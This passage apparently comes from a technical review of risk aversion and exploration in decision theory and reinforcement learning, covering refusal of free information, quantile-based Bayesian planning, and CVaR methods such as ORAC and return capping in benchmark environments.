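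In a tax example from the same paper, a worker makes the more familiar mistake of assuming a flat tax rate. Low effort is really worth 0.75 after tax, and high effort is worth 0.60 after tax and the burden of the extra work. The average tax rate at high effort is 50%, so the worker assumes that low effort would also be taxed at 50%, rather than the true 25%, and would be worth only 0.50. The worker therefore stays at high effort, estimating its value correctly but underestimating the value of low effort. Enough concern that the model might be wrong would move the worker to low effort, because uncertainty about the tax rate matters more when income is larger. Lanzani also finds that such concern can worsen some other biases, including the neglect of correlations.

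This is good evidence against the idea that caution generally causes error, but it concerns errors that show up in the learner's data. The delivery robot's false belief about braking would not trigger Lanzani's rule in training, because the robot meets no ice on Road A and its models therefore fit its records perfectly.

### Refusing evidence that costs nothing

An untried option may be bad, so a learner risks a loss by trying it. Some philosophers and economists make the stronger claim that certain risk-averse agents may rationally refuse even free information.

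In 1967, the mathematician I. J. Good proved that refusing information is never the better choice for agents that maximise expected utility, under conditions that Campbell-Moore and Salow set out in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (2019). The agent must give up nothing to get the evidence, the evidence must be potentially relevant, and the agent must be certain to process it rationally. Whatever the evidence turns out to be, the option that then looks best is at least as good, by the updated probabilities, as the option the agent would have chosen without looking. Looking first is therefore at least as good on average across the possible evidence, and it is strictly better if the evidence might change the agent's choice to something it then prefers.

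The proof relies on averaging by probability, which some theories of risk aversion reject. Buchak defends one such theory, risk-weighted expected utility, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*. An agent following it starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by r(*x*), where *x* is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(*x*) = *x*, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(*x*) = *x*², improvements count for less, so the worst outcome counts for more.

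Campbell-Moore and Salow apply this to a lottery with 100 tickets, based on a well-known puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe lottery | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Risky lottery | $0 | $2,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose utility equals money and r(*x*) is *x*². The risky lottery pays at least $1,000 with probability 0.99 and $2,000 with probability 0.10. The agent values it at 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.10² × 1,000, or about $990, so it takes the safe lottery.

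Now somebody offers to tell the agent, for free, whether its ticket is one of the first eleven. If it is, the risky lottery pays $2,000 with probability 10/11 and is worth about $1,653 to the agent, so the agent would switch to it. If it isn't, both lotteries pay $1,000. Accepting the information therefore has the same results as choosing the risky lottery from the start, which the agent values at $990. The agent would pay up to $9.90 to avoid being told.

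Buchak's explanation is that evidence can mislead. An agent holding ticket 1 would learn that its ticket is among the first eleven, switch, and get nothing instead of $1,000. The chance of a better choice always outweighs this danger for an agent that maximises expected utility, but it may not for one that gives extra weight to the worst outcome.

The refusal also depends on how the agent plans. Campbell-Moore and Salow assume that the agent will do whatever looks best once it has the evidence, and that it knows this in advance. If the agent could commit to the safe lottery beforehand, the information would do it no harm, because the agent could ignore it.

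Buchak has suggested that refusing evidence might serve an agent's practical goals and still be a failure by the standards of inquiry, which concern having accurate beliefs. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that this defence fails because new evidence can move a belief away from the truth, and an agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes can give extra weight to that one. If Buchak's kind of risk aversion is rational, avoiding evidence can be reasonable even for an agent that wants only accuracy. They leave open whether to accept this conclusion or reject the theory that leads to it. Richard Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs argue that only agents who maximise expected utility are rational, which Buchak disputes.

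The agent must also know how to revise its beliefs when it receives information. In *Accurate Updating for the Risk-Sensitive*, Campbell-Moore and Salow (2020) examine which ways of doing so best promote accuracy when the agent does not choose by expected utility. *Risk Aversion and Elite-Group Ignorance* applies the debate to a practical case, questioning whether Good's theorem justifies assuming that people will take in accurate information about inequalities between social groups.

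### Which kinds of risk aversion are affected

An expected utility maximizer with a concave utility function has no reason to refuse free information, because Good's theorem holds for any utility function, including the one that Forethought recommends for risk-averse AIs. The cautious controller would likewise accept a free measurement of the gain. An agent with Forethought's utility function may still decline to gamble its money on an experiment.

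An agent that maximises CVaR can refuse information. At the 20% level, it values the risky lottery at $950, because the worst fifth of outcomes is one part zero and nineteen parts $1,000. If it learns that its ticket is among the first eleven, that value rises to about $1,091, and the agent switches from the $1,000 alternative to the risky lottery. Before learning anything, it values the plan that includes this switch at only $950, so it prefers to keep the $1,000 alternative and go without the information.

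Ambiguity aversion can have the same effect. Suppose a third of the balls in an urn are black, and the rest are either all yellow or all green, with equal probability. One ball is drawn. The square-root learner prefers to bet that the ball is not black, which wins with a known probability of two thirds, than that it is not yellow, which it values at 0.62. If it first hears that the ball is not green, it switches to "not yellow", because it now values that bet at 0.47 and "not black" at 0.375. If it hears that the ball is green, both bets win. Hearing the information first is therefore equivalent to betting on "not yellow" from the start, which the learner values less than betting on "not black", so it declines the information.

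The learner need not refuse all information. In the earlier example, it would give up some reward to learn the truth about the untried option, because it would then know which option is better. A system averse to ambiguity may therefore accept some warnings and avoid others, depending on how they would change its later choices.

### From a lost reward to a crash

These learners mostly lose reward. The square-root learner gives up 0.76 per period if the untried option is good. If the known option then becomes unavailable, the learner has to take the untried one and ends up better off. The agent that refuses to hear about its lottery ticket avoids a 1% chance of getting nothing. As with the hot stove effect, the beliefs that persist are usually too pessimistic.

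Harm requires both a mistaken belief, like the delivery robot's belief about braking, and an event that forces the learner to act on it, like the closure of Road A. The 2015 and 2019 theorems don't cover such events because both assume that the environment never changes.

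## A Bayesian agent that plans for the bad end of its beliefs

The learners in these economic models choose among a few options. An agent that moves through many states faces a harder problem, because an action's value depends on where it leads and what the agent can do from there. *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (Song, Wang and Zhou, 2026) studies such an agent and uses a single number to set how pessimistically it plans. The same pessimism prevents a large loss in one of the paper's examples and traps the agent in another.

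### A quantile instead of an average

The agent knows the rewards but not where its actions lead. For each action in each state, it keeps a posterior, a probability distribution over the possible transition probabilities given its data. At first, it treats every set of transition probabilities as equally likely. Each time it sees where an action leads, it updates only the posterior for that action in that state.

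A standard planner values an action at its reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. This agent is unsure of the transition probabilities, so it is unsure of that expectation too. It works out how the expectation is distributed under its posterior and uses a quantile of that distribution:

value of action = reward + γ × (α-quantile of the expected next value).

With α at 0.1, the agent uses a figure that it thinks the true expectation has only a 10% chance of falling below.

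Suppose an action leads either to a state worth 10 or to one worth 0. Before the agent tries it, the chance of reaching the good state could be anything from 0 to 1. The average estimate of the next value is 5, but the 10% quantile is only 1. After the agent tries the action four times and reaches the good state each time, the average is 8.3 and the 10% quantile is 6.3.

In *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Han, He and Liu (2025) separate this attitude from aversion to chance. They apply one risk measure to the outcomes within each model and another across the models. For example, a policymaker might try to raise the average income of the poorest 5%, and judge each policy by the worst half of the plausible income distributions. Song and colleagues' agent is pessimistic only across models. Within a model it uses the ordinary average,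 so once it knows the odds of a gamble, it is risk-neutral.

### Where the penalty shrinks

When the agent has plenty of data, using the quantile changes the expected next value by about

quantile score × spread of next values / √visits.

The quantile score is the matching point on a standard normal curve. It is −1.28 for the 10% quantile, 0 for the 50% quantile and +1.28 for the 90% quantile. The spread is the standard deviation of the next state's value under the true probabilities. With a spread of 2, the penalty at the 10% quantile is about 1.28 after 4 visits and 0.13 after 400. At the 90% quantile, the agent adds a bonus of the same size, so it seeks out what it doesn't know.

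Penalties also accumulate along a path. If the discount factor is 0.9 and every state has the same penalty, the agent undervalues its policy by nine times that penalty. After 4 visits to each state, the total is about 11.5.

The penalty shrinks only for actions the agent tries. Song and colleagues prove the formula for an agent that follows one policy and keeps returning to every state, so it covers only the actions that policy takes. If the agent has tried one action 400 times and another 4 times, both with a spread of 2, the less familiar action has to look better by about 1.15 before the agent will choose it, and that gap remains as long as the agent avoids the action.

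This is not a drawback for an agent that learns from a fixed set of records, since it can't collect more data anyway. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes pessimism as a design principle for that setting. It describes optimism as the standard strategy for agents that gather their own data, because raising the estimated value of uncertain actions leads the agent to try them.

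The penalty gives the agent a guarantee about its policy. Suppose the guarantee is a lower bound on the policy's true value that holds in all states at once with 90% probability. Finding the policy with the best such bound is computationally intractable in general, but planning with a low enough quantile at each state gives a safe underestimate. With 16 states, the required quantile is about 0.7%. Planning at the 20% quantile guarantees only a 2.8% probability that the bound holds, although the actual probability may be much higher.

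### Caution before an irreversible choice

In the example where robustness helps, the agent can take a safe action that gives a small reward and leaves it where it is. A risky action gives no reward at first and leads to one of two states, depending on which of two models is true. The agent cannot leave either state. At every step, one gives a reward of 1 and the other gives a negative reward.

Suppose the safe action gives a reward of 0.5, the bad state gives −1 per step, the discount factor is 0.9, and the agent assigns the good model a probability of 80%. Always taking the safe action is worth 5. The risky action is worth 9 under the good model and −9 under the bad one, a weighted average of 5.4. A risk-neutral planner therefore takes the risky action and has a 20% chance of ending up 14 below the best policy. An agent that plans at the 20% quantile or lower values the risky action at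 −9, so it takes the safe action. Its largest possible shortfall from the best policy is 4, which occurs if the good model is true.

The cautious agent gives up 0.4 on average and avoids a one-in-five chance of a loss more than three times its own worst case. It would learn which model is true by taking the risky action, but too late to use that information.

A quantile is an unreliable form of caution, though, because it doesn't reflect how bad the outcomes below the cut-off are. Suppose the bad model is only 5% likely but its bad state gives a reward of −50 per step. The risky action is now worth about −14 on average, so a risk-neutral planner refuses it. An agent that plans for the 10% quantile values the action at 9 and accepts it. An agent that used CVaR at 10% would average over the worst 10% of outcomes, including the bad model, and refuse. Wang and Zhou used CVaR in the earlier work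 this paper builds on.

### A test the agent never runs

In the opposing example, the agent can find out which model is true before it commits. It again has a safe action that gives a reward of 0.5 and keeps it in the same state. It can also run a test, which gives no reward and moves it to one of two lookout states, depending on which model is true. At either lookout, it can take a safe reward of 0.5 per step forever or move on. Moving on gives no reward at first, then 1 per step under the good model and 0 under the bad one.

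If the good model is true, the best plan is to run the test and then move on. The agent earns nothing for two steps and 1 per step after that, which is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1, compared with 5 for staying put. If the bad model is true, the agent can take the safe payment at the lookout, so it gives up only the first payment of 0.5 by running the test.

An agent with a fixed low quantile never runs the test. It plans as though its beliefs will stay as they are, so it expects that even at a lookout it would distrust moving on and take the safe reward. That makes the test worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, less than the 5 it gets by staying. The safe action produces the same observations under both models, so the agent's beliefs never change and it makes the same choice at every later step. Song and colleagues call this a self-confirming trap, and it has the same structure as self-confirming equilibria in economics.

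Under the good model, the agent's regret is 8.1 − 5 = 3.1 at every step, which adds up to 310 over 100 steps. This total overstates the reward it has missed, because each step's regret covers all future reward from that step on, so the same missed reward is counted more than once. Over those 100 steps, the agent collects 50 when it could have collected 98.

Pessimism only partly explains the trap. The table shows how likely the good model has to seem to each planner before it runs the test.

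| Planner | Runs the test if the good model's probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| Neutral, and allows for what the test will reveal | 14% |
| Neutral, but plans as though its beliefs will not change | 62% |
| Plans at the 10% quantile | 90% |

When the good model's probability is between 14% and 62%, a neutral planner also gets stuck if it overlooks the value of learning. Between 62% and 90%, only the pessimist gets stuck. The pessimist would stay stuck even if it accounted for what the test will reveal. Testing and then choosing well is worth 8.1 under the good model and 4.5 under the bad one, so the 10% quantile is 4.5 whenever the bad model has a probability of at least 10%. The cautious delivery robot refused to try Road B for a similar reason.

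### Moving from pessimism to optimism

The remedy that Song and colleagues propose is to raise the quantile during training, and to raise it most for the actions that the agent has neglected. The agent replans at random intervals, every 10 steps on average when the discount factor is 0.9. At its *k*th plan, it uses the quantile

1 − δ × relative visits × ln(2*k*)/√*k*,

or a fixed floor if that is higher. Relative visits are the number of times the agent has taken an action in a state, divided by the average over all actions and states, with untried actions counted as one visit. A larger δ keeps the agent cautious for longer.

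Suppose there are six states with two actions each, δ is 5, and the floor is 0.2. If the agent stays in one state and repeats one action, the quantiles change roughly as follows.

| Steps so far | Quantile for the repeated action | Quantile for an untried action |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.97 |

This frees the agent from the trap. The quantiles for the test and for moving on eventually rise high enough to select the good model, however unlikely the agent thinks that model is, so the agent runs the test.

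The same schedule would also lead the agent to take the irreversible gamble. Once the quantile for the risky action passes 0.2, the agent values that action at 9 and takes it. The chance of disaster is still 20%, because the safe action reveals nothing about the risky one. The general algorithm has a similar limitation because it learns about each action in each state separately. In a thousand steps elsewhere, the agent can learn what other states are worth and how to leave them, but not where an untried action leads. Early caution is therefore most useful when the agent can spend the time learning how to recover from a mistake.

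Wang and Zhou had instead combined a pessimistic agent with a separate exploration bonus. The bonus is largest when the agent has little data, so it can outweigh the pessimism just when the agent's estimates are least reliable. The newer schedule avoids this by delaying exploration.

### What the bounds guarantee

With the schedule, the agent's total expected regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of steps, so training for 100 times as long multiplies it by about 10, instead of by 100 as in the trap. The bound holds on average over the environments the agent's prior allows, so it doesn't rule out steady losses in a particular one. A similar bound holds when regret is measured against the best pessimistic plan instead of the best policy for the true environment.

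Early caution adds a term proportional to δ to the first bound. Song and colleagues note that setting δ to one over the square root of the number of state-action pairs keeps this term comparable to the rest of the bound, and gives about the same growth rate as the best existing Bayesian methods. With six states and two actions, that value is 0.29, and the quantile for an action with average visits never falls below about 0.7, so the agent is optimistic from the start. The experiments use values of 5 and 10, which make the agent noticeably cautious but also increase the bound.

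### Two kinds of test environment

One set of experiments uses RiverSwim, a task that requires persistent exploration. The agent starts at the left end of a row of six or ten states, where it can collect a reward of 0.005 per step. A far larger reward lies at the right end. Song and colleagues ran each method 100 times and compared the adaptive agent with agents fixed at the 10%, 30% and 50% quantiles. They also tested posterior sampling, which draws one model at random from the agent's beliefs and acts as though it were true.

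With six states, the agent at the 10% quantile stayed near the start and earned little more than 0.005 per step. The agent at the 50% quantile, which is roughly risk-neutral, reached the right end more often. With ten states, all three fixed agents stayed near the start and their regret grew almost linearly. The adaptive agent had lower regret than posterior sampling in both versions. Since the roughly neutral agent also failed with ten states, these results show that agents need to explore deliberately more than they show a weakness specific to caution.

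The other environment, a slippery 4-by-4 grid with a goal and four holes, penalizes careless exploration. An agent in a hole has only a 20% chance of getting out at each step. One action looks like a shortcut to the goal but drops the agent into a hole 70% or 90% of the time, depending on the version of the environment. Under the agent's initial beliefs, the average probability that this action leads to that hole is only one in 16.

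Here, every quantile agent had lower regret than posterior sampling, which sometimes drew a model in which the shortcut was safe. The agent at 30% generally had lower regret than the one at 50%, but the agent at 10% could do worse than the one at 30%. The adaptive agent again had lower regret than posterior sampling, and its policies generally had the best guaranteed values under its own beliefs.

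The choice of δ made little difference on a version of the grid without the short cut, where raising it from 5 to 15 lowered total regret from 297 to 288. The adaptive method needs more computation than posterior sampling, however. In a continuous version of the grid, its runs took 21.2 minutes on average, compared with 5.5 for posterior sampling.

### Less pessimism early and more later

*SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) argues for the reverse order, with pessimism kept low early in training so that it doesn't suppress exploration, then raised later to guard against the remaining uncertainty.

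SHAPO works on a policy that gives each action a probability. Ordinary training adjusts the policy's parameters to make successful actions more likely. SHAPO first finds a slightly different policy that it estimates would do worse, calculates the adjustment that would improve that worse policy, and applies it to the real one. The parameter δ_down limits how much the worse policy may differ from the real one.

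In a simplified case, this makes the policy learn more from rare bad actions and less from rare good ones. Suppose the policy samples actions from a normal distribution and picks one three standard deviations from the mean. With δ_down at 0.005, a bad result pushes the policy away from that action about 30% more strongly than usual, and a good result pulls the policy toward it about 24% less strongly. At 0.0001, the setting that most often worked best in the experiments, both differences are about 4%.

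Mani and colleagues also interpret the worse policy as a low quantile of the agent's beliefs about its own performance. If *n* is the number of independent samples the policy is based on, the quantile score is −√(2*n*δ_down). With δ_down fixed at 0.0001, the implied quantile is 33% after 1,000 samples and 8% after 10,000. After 100,000 it is about four in a million, which is hard to take literally when the experiments run for millions of steps. They note that successive steps are correlated, so the effective number of samples is smaller, but nobody knows by how much.

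Adding SHAPO to existing safe-learning methods improved safety, performance or both on each of four simulated tasks, over five runs per setting. In two of the tasks, a robot has to reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards, and in the other two, a walking robot has to move fast without falling. SHAPO made little difference in a separate test on a simulated cheetah that cannot fail.

The evidence for the order in which pessimism is applied is weaker than the evidence for the method itself. Mani and colleagues also tried a fixed quantile, which makes the adjustment shrink as data accumulate, and it beat the baseline too. Quantiles as far apart as 1% and 40% both worked well. Mani and colleagues did not test a schedule that starts pessimistic and becomes optimistic.

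*Risk Perspective Exploration in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an older method that also starts agents off risk-seeking, then moves them to a chosen level of risk. This sped up learning and improved final results in simulated combat, especially on the hardest tasks, though a longer transition made results worse. The level of risk here refers to how the agent treats the spread of returns, not uncertainty about the model.

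### Whether the two recommendations conflict

Part of the conflict comes from how the two papers measure pessimism. SHAPO's worse policy stays equally far from the real one throughout training. The implied quantile falls only because the assumed uncertainty shrinks, so SHAPO's increasing pessimism is largely a failure to become less cautious. In Song and colleagues' formula, keeping the penalty at 1.28 between 4 and 400 visits would require the quantile score to go from −1.28 to −12.8. By that measure the agent becomes ten times as pessimistic, but it treats the action with the same caution as before.

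The methods also protect against different things. Song and colleagues want to prevent bad decisions based on unreliable estimates, and they explicitly exclude dangers in the environment itself. Such estimates improve with data, so it makes sense for the protection to fade. Mani and colleagues want fewer falls and collisions, including rare ones, throughout training, and a robot can still fall after millions of steps.

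At the start of training, Song and colleagues would keep an agent away from an unfamiliar action until it has learned more elsewhere, while Mani and colleagues would let it explore. The better choice depends on how much damage an early mistake does and whether the agent can recover from it. When an early mistake could destroy a robot, waiting helps only if the robot can learn something in the meantime that makes the later attempt safer.

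If an agent will later face a changed environment, when it explores matters less than whether it explores at all before training ends. If training under Song and colleagues' schedule stops early, the agent remains pessimistic and ignorant. A SHAPO agent collects varied experience early but may later forget it, as Lipton and colleagues' agents forgot catastrophes.

### What would turn missed reward into harm

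Neither paper changes the environment after training. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does, using policies trained on fixed records, some selected for pessimism and others for optimism. Each policy then trained for another 100,000 steps in a live task. In all four settings, the pessimistic policies did better when the task stayed the same, and the optimistic ones did better when it was new. This is direct evidence that pessimism can hinder later adaptation, but the comparison measures only performance, so it doesn't show which policies did more damage during the further training.

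In the example where the agent never runs the test, losing the safe action at the start would do little harm, much as with the square-root learner's untried option. The agent would have to run the test, and would learn the true model from it before committing itself.

The agent's ignorance is hazardous only if the place it avoided contains a danger it can't recognise on arrival and leaves it no safe action. Suppose that each lookout has two exits that look identical, one leading to a reward of 1 per step and the other to a reward of −1 per step. During training, engineers rescue any agent that takes the wrong exit. After training, the rescues stop, and the safe actions at the start and at the lookouts disappear. An agent that explored in training knows which exit to take, and from the lookout its future is worth 9. Planning for the worst doesn't help the cautious agent choose, because both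 exits look equally bad to it, so it has to guess, and half the time its future is worth −9.

Even then, the cautious agent does not necessarily do more harm in total. Both agents have an even chance of taking the wrong exit the first time, but the explorer makes its first attempt where engineers can rescue it. Which agent does more harm in total therefore depends on the same comparison as for the delivery robot.

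## Deep reinforcement learning in a maze with a guarded short cut

Song and colleagues' agents keep a separate record for every action in every state. Larger problems have too many states for that, so deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks to estimate how good each action is and choose one. In one small maze, caution often stops such a learner from finding a safe route to its goal.

### A short path and a long one

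GuardedMaze is a grid with two routes to a goal. The short route passes a spot where a guard sometimes imposes a very high cost, while the long route always has the same acceptable cost. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) use it in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* to test whether risk aversion can leave an agent stuck.

In this version of the maze, the agent loses 1 point per step for the first 32 steps and gains 16 points if it reaches the goal. Costs count separately from these points. The short path costs 2 without a guard and 20 with one, and the long path always costs 4. A guard is present in 10% or 15% of episodes, depending on the experiment. The agent observes only its own position, so it cannot see the guard.

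The agent has to keep its cost within a limit of 5. For a risk-neutral agent, the limit applies to the average cost. The short path meets this limit, with an average cost of 3.8 when a guard is present in 10% of episodes and 4.7 when a guard is present in 15%. For the risk-averse agents, the limit applies to CVaR, the average cost over the worst 5% of episodes. A guard is present in all of those episodes, so the short path has a CVaR of 20, and only the long path is acceptable. An agent that stays away from both paths incurs no cost and so also meets the limit, but it scores about −32.

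### An agent that takes neither path

The risk-averse agent in the study is Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), which Yang and colleagues developed earlier. One network, the actor, chooses actions, while others, called critics, estimate future reward and the distribution of future costs. The agent looks for actions with high reward after subtracting a penalty for worst-case cost, and it adjusts the size of that penalty during training.

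McCarthy and colleagues trained each kind of agent in ten runs of 500,000 steps. The risk-neutral agent took the short path in every run, as its objective requires. WCSAC learned the long path in six of ten runs when the guard appeared in 15% of episodes, but in only three of ten when it appeared in 10%. In failed runs, WCSAC could get stuck in a policy of taking neither path.

McCarthy and colleagues attribute this to an inflated estimate of the long path's cost, which the agent never corrects because it avoids that path. If they are right, WCSAC is left with a model error that overstates the path's danger. However, they infer this from the agent's behaviour and do not report its cost estimates.

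A stuck agent is useless but does no harm in this maze. Its cost is zero, compared with 4 per episode for an agent on the long path and about 4 or 5 on average for the risk-neutral agent. The inflated estimate could become dangerous if the agent later had to reach the goal. For example, an agent that estimated the worst-case cost at 25 for the long path and 20 for the short one would choose the short path, where the guard is.

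### Optimism about ignorance, caution about chance

McCarthy and colleagues' remedy, Optimistic Risk-averse Actor-Critic (ORAC), keeps WCSAC's cautious policy but collects data with a separate one that explores more. To choose an exploratory action, ORAC starts from the action the cautious policy favours and shifts it towards actions that might have a high reward and a low worst-case cost. It uses disagreement among its critics as a measure of uncertainty, adding a multiple of the disagreement to the reward estimate and subtracting a multiple from the cost estimate.

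Suppose two critics estimate the worst-case cost of the long path at 5 and 9. The average is 7, which is over the limit, so a cautious agent has reason to avoid the path. The standard deviation is 2, and in the maze ORAC subtracts twice that from the average to get an optimistic cost of 3. Because this is under the limit, ORAC also reduces the weight on cost. If that weight was 1, it falls to zero, and reward alone determines the direction of the shift. Once the agent has taken the path a few times and incurred a cost of 4 each time, both estimates should move towards 4.

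ORAC is optimistic only where its critics disagree. Each critic still estimates a full distribution of costs, and ORAC still averages the worst 5% of it. Once the critics agree that a guard sometimes imposes a cost of 20, the optimism disappears and the short path remains unacceptable. The method has the same weakness as other measures based on disagreement, since ORAC would have no reason to try the long path if both critics estimated its cost at 7.

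ORAC learned the long path in all ten runs with the more frequent guard and in eight of ten with the rarer one. Over both settings, it succeeded in 18 of 20 runs and WCSAC in 9 of 20, a difference that is unlikely to be luck. McCarthy and colleagues also report that ORAC learned faster, taking 230,000 steps on average against WCSAC's 308,000 with the more frequent guard, and 263,000 against 425,000 with the rarer one. These averages count each failed run as 500,000 steps. WCSAC's successful runs with the more frequent guard took about 180,000 steps, which is faster than ORAC, so ORAC's advantage there is that it gets stuck less often.

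ORAC is optimistic about reward as well as cost, and either kind of optimism could have got the agent unstuck, so the maze results don't establish that an inflated cost estimate had been holding it back. The experimenters also placed a small bonus in one corner to draw agents towards the long path, because agents in early trials had not explored it enough.

Caution causes much less trouble for a planner that can simulate the maze before it acts. *Beyond Expected Values* (2026) tests planners that search through simulated futures in another version of the maze. Three standard planners each had about 60 catastrophic encounters with the guard, while two risk-averse planners had 1.3 and 0. The risk-averse planners also came closer to the best achievable CVaR. Because these planners can examine a dangerous route in simulation, they can avoid it and still learn about its risks.

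### Simulated robots and a building

McCarthy and colleagues also compared the agents on two tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated environments. In both, a robot has to avoid obstacles. It has to reach a goal in PointGoal1 and press the correct button in PointButton1, where some of the obstacles move. Each unsafe event counts as 1, and the limit is 10 per episode. The agents trained for 5 million steps in each of ten runs, with the limit applied to either the worst half or the worst quarter of episodes.

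| Task and episodes counted | WCSAC reward | ORAC reward | WCSAC cost in those episodes | ORAC cost in those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, worst half | 33.8 | 34.2 | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| PointGoal1, worst quarter | 32.1 | 32.8 | 10.6 | 10.0 |
| PointButton1, worst half | 14.2 | 13.9 | 11.9 | 9.6 |
| PointButton1, worst quarter | 10.1 | 11.2 | 11.4 | 12.7 |

The differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Only the worst-half setting of PointButton1 shows a clear safety benefit, and that benefit depends on how optimistic ORAC is. McCarthy and colleagues tried five combinations of optimism about reward and cost there, and only the one in the table met the limit. In the other four, the cost in the worst half ranged from 10.3 to 14.3.

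Risk aversion itself makes a much larger difference. In PointGoal1, the risk-neutral agent earned a reward of 35.1, slightly more than the cautious agents, but its average cost was 15.5, compared with about 5 for WCSAC and ORAC at the milder setting. Unlike in the maze, WCSAC did not get stuck. One likely reason is that these tasks reward every bit of progress towards the goal, so an agent doesn't have to complete a long, unfamiliar route before it gets any reward.

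It is less clear which method does more damage during training. In PointGoal1, ORAC had lower costs and higher reward than WCSAC in test runs early in training, but these tests do not count the costs the agents incurred while exploring. McCarthy and colleagues say that ORAC does not guarantee safe exploration and is meant only to produce a policy that is safe in use. The study therefore shows that optimistic exploration can lead to a better final policy, but not that it reduces total harm.

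In the last environment, CityLearn, an agent manages a building's energy for a simulated month. It tries to keep the indoor temperature close to a target and to draw little power from the grid. Power cuts occur at random, so a cautious agent should keep energy stored in a battery. The cost limit is 720, and the risk-averse agents apply it to the worst 5% of months.

| Agent | Reward | Average cost | Cost in worst 5% | Share of outage steps outside the temperature limits |
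|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | −606 | 773 | 861 | 0.73 |
| WCSAC | −1,418 | 623 | 700 | 0.70 |
| ORAC | −1,299 | 630 | 703 | 0.65 |

Both cautious agents met the limit, and ORAC earned more than WCSAC at almost the same cost. Both also kept the temperature within limits more often during power cuts than the risk-neutral agent, although the risk-neutral agent left slightly less energy demand unmet. Power cuts happen whatever an agent does, so even a cautious agent collects data about them and can use those data to prepare.

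### Successes that the learning rule discards

An agent can also fail in the maze after finding the long path many times. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022), which introduced the maze, calls this "blindness to success". It affects policy-gradient methods, which run a batch of episodes and then make the actions from better episodes more likely. The usual version for CVaR learns only from the worst few percent of the batch, so it discards the good episodes.

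In the original maze, a guard is present in 20% of episodes and deducts a random amount, averaging 32, from the agent's points. There is no separate penalty. An agent that wanders without meeting the guard or reaching the goal scores exactly −32.

Suppose a batch contains 400 episodes, and the learner uses the worst 5%, or 20 of them. In 100 episodes the agent wandered and scored −32, and in the other 300 it took the long path and did better. All of the worst 20 episodes then scored −32. The learning rule weights each episode by

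episode's return − return at the 5% cut-off.

The cut-off is also −32, so every weight is zero and the policy does not change. The next batch comes from the same policy, so the same thing will almost certainly happen again.

Greenberg and colleagues call this flat stretch of equally bad returns a tail barrier. If it covers a fraction β of the returns and the learner uses only the worst fraction α, with β larger than α, the probability of escaping within *n* updates is at most

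*n* × e^(−2*N*(β − α)²),

where *N* is the number of episodes in a batch. To escape, the learner needs a batch with fewer than 20 wandering episodes when it expects 100. Even with a million updates, the probability is below one in 10 million.

In the experiment, the agent took the long path in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but none of those episodes was ever among the worst 5%. As many as 90% of episodes could end with the same low return. Larger batches did not help, because according to the formula, escape becomes even less likely as *N* grows.

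Blindness to success leads to a poor policy, but it doesn't necessarily cause an error in a world model. The agent's records contain many safe trips along the long path, which a different learning rule could use. A learner that fitted a world model to those records would learn that route. By contrast, McCarthy and colleagues think WCSAC lacks the data to correct its estimate.

The resulting policy can be bad even by a cautious learner's own standard. In a second test, a car had to follow an erratic driver as closely as possible without crashing. The worst 1% of episodes were worse under the ordinary CVaR method than under a risk-neutral method, although the CVaR method was optimized for exactly those episodes.

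### Starting risk-neutral

Greenberg and colleagues' remedy is to train on the whole batch of episodes at first, then gradually narrow to the worst 5%. In the maze, the narrowing takes the first 200 of 250 updates, so after 100 updates the learner uses about the worst half. Early in training, the learning rule therefore uses the good episodes too, and their returns differ enough to provide an update direction.

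A risk-neutral start was not enough by itself, because the agent learned the short path, which has the higher average return, and did not switch to the long path as its caution increased. The full method therefore also makes guards with large penalties appear more often during training. The agent learned the long path when the risk-neutral start was combined with these more frequent guards, but with the guards alone it stayed blind to success. In the driving test, the full method reduced the cost in the worst 1% of episodes by 28%.

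Experimenters must be able to control the danger, which is possible in a simulator but harder elsewhere. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) avoids this requirement by combining a risk-neutral policy with an adjustable one. In the maze, risk-averse and risk-neutral agents need to act differently mainly near the start. The risk-neutral policy can guide the agent for most of the journey, so the agent reaches the goal often enough to remove the flat tail.

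Later methods try to learn from every episode without first becoming risk-neutral. *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) keeps good episodes but limits how much they count. With a cap of −20, a trip that scored −12 counts as −20, which is still better than wandering at −32, so the policy moves towards the long path. But a lucky trip past an absent guard earns no credit above the cap. Mead, Costen and colleagues prove that, with the right cap, maximising the average capped return also maximises CVaR. That cap is the return at which the worst few percent of outcomes begin under the best cautious policy. The learner does not know it in advance, so it has to estimate it during training.

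Mead and colleagues also warn that a risk-neutral start can trap a learner when the risk-neutral and cautious policies are far apart. In one of their test games, a player starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning. The best risk-neutral policy bets everything every time, ending with 1,024 tokens about 26% of the time and nothing otherwise. A learner that has settled on this policy would have to change almost every bet to become cautious.

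*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) uses the fact that CVaR is an average of quantiles. CVaR at 10%, for example, is the average of all the quantiles below 10%. A learner can estimate quantiles step by step from every episode, whereas the usual CVaR method uses only the worst episodes. Luo and Delage calculate CVaR both ways and combine the resulting updates, so good episodes influence the policy without changing its objective.

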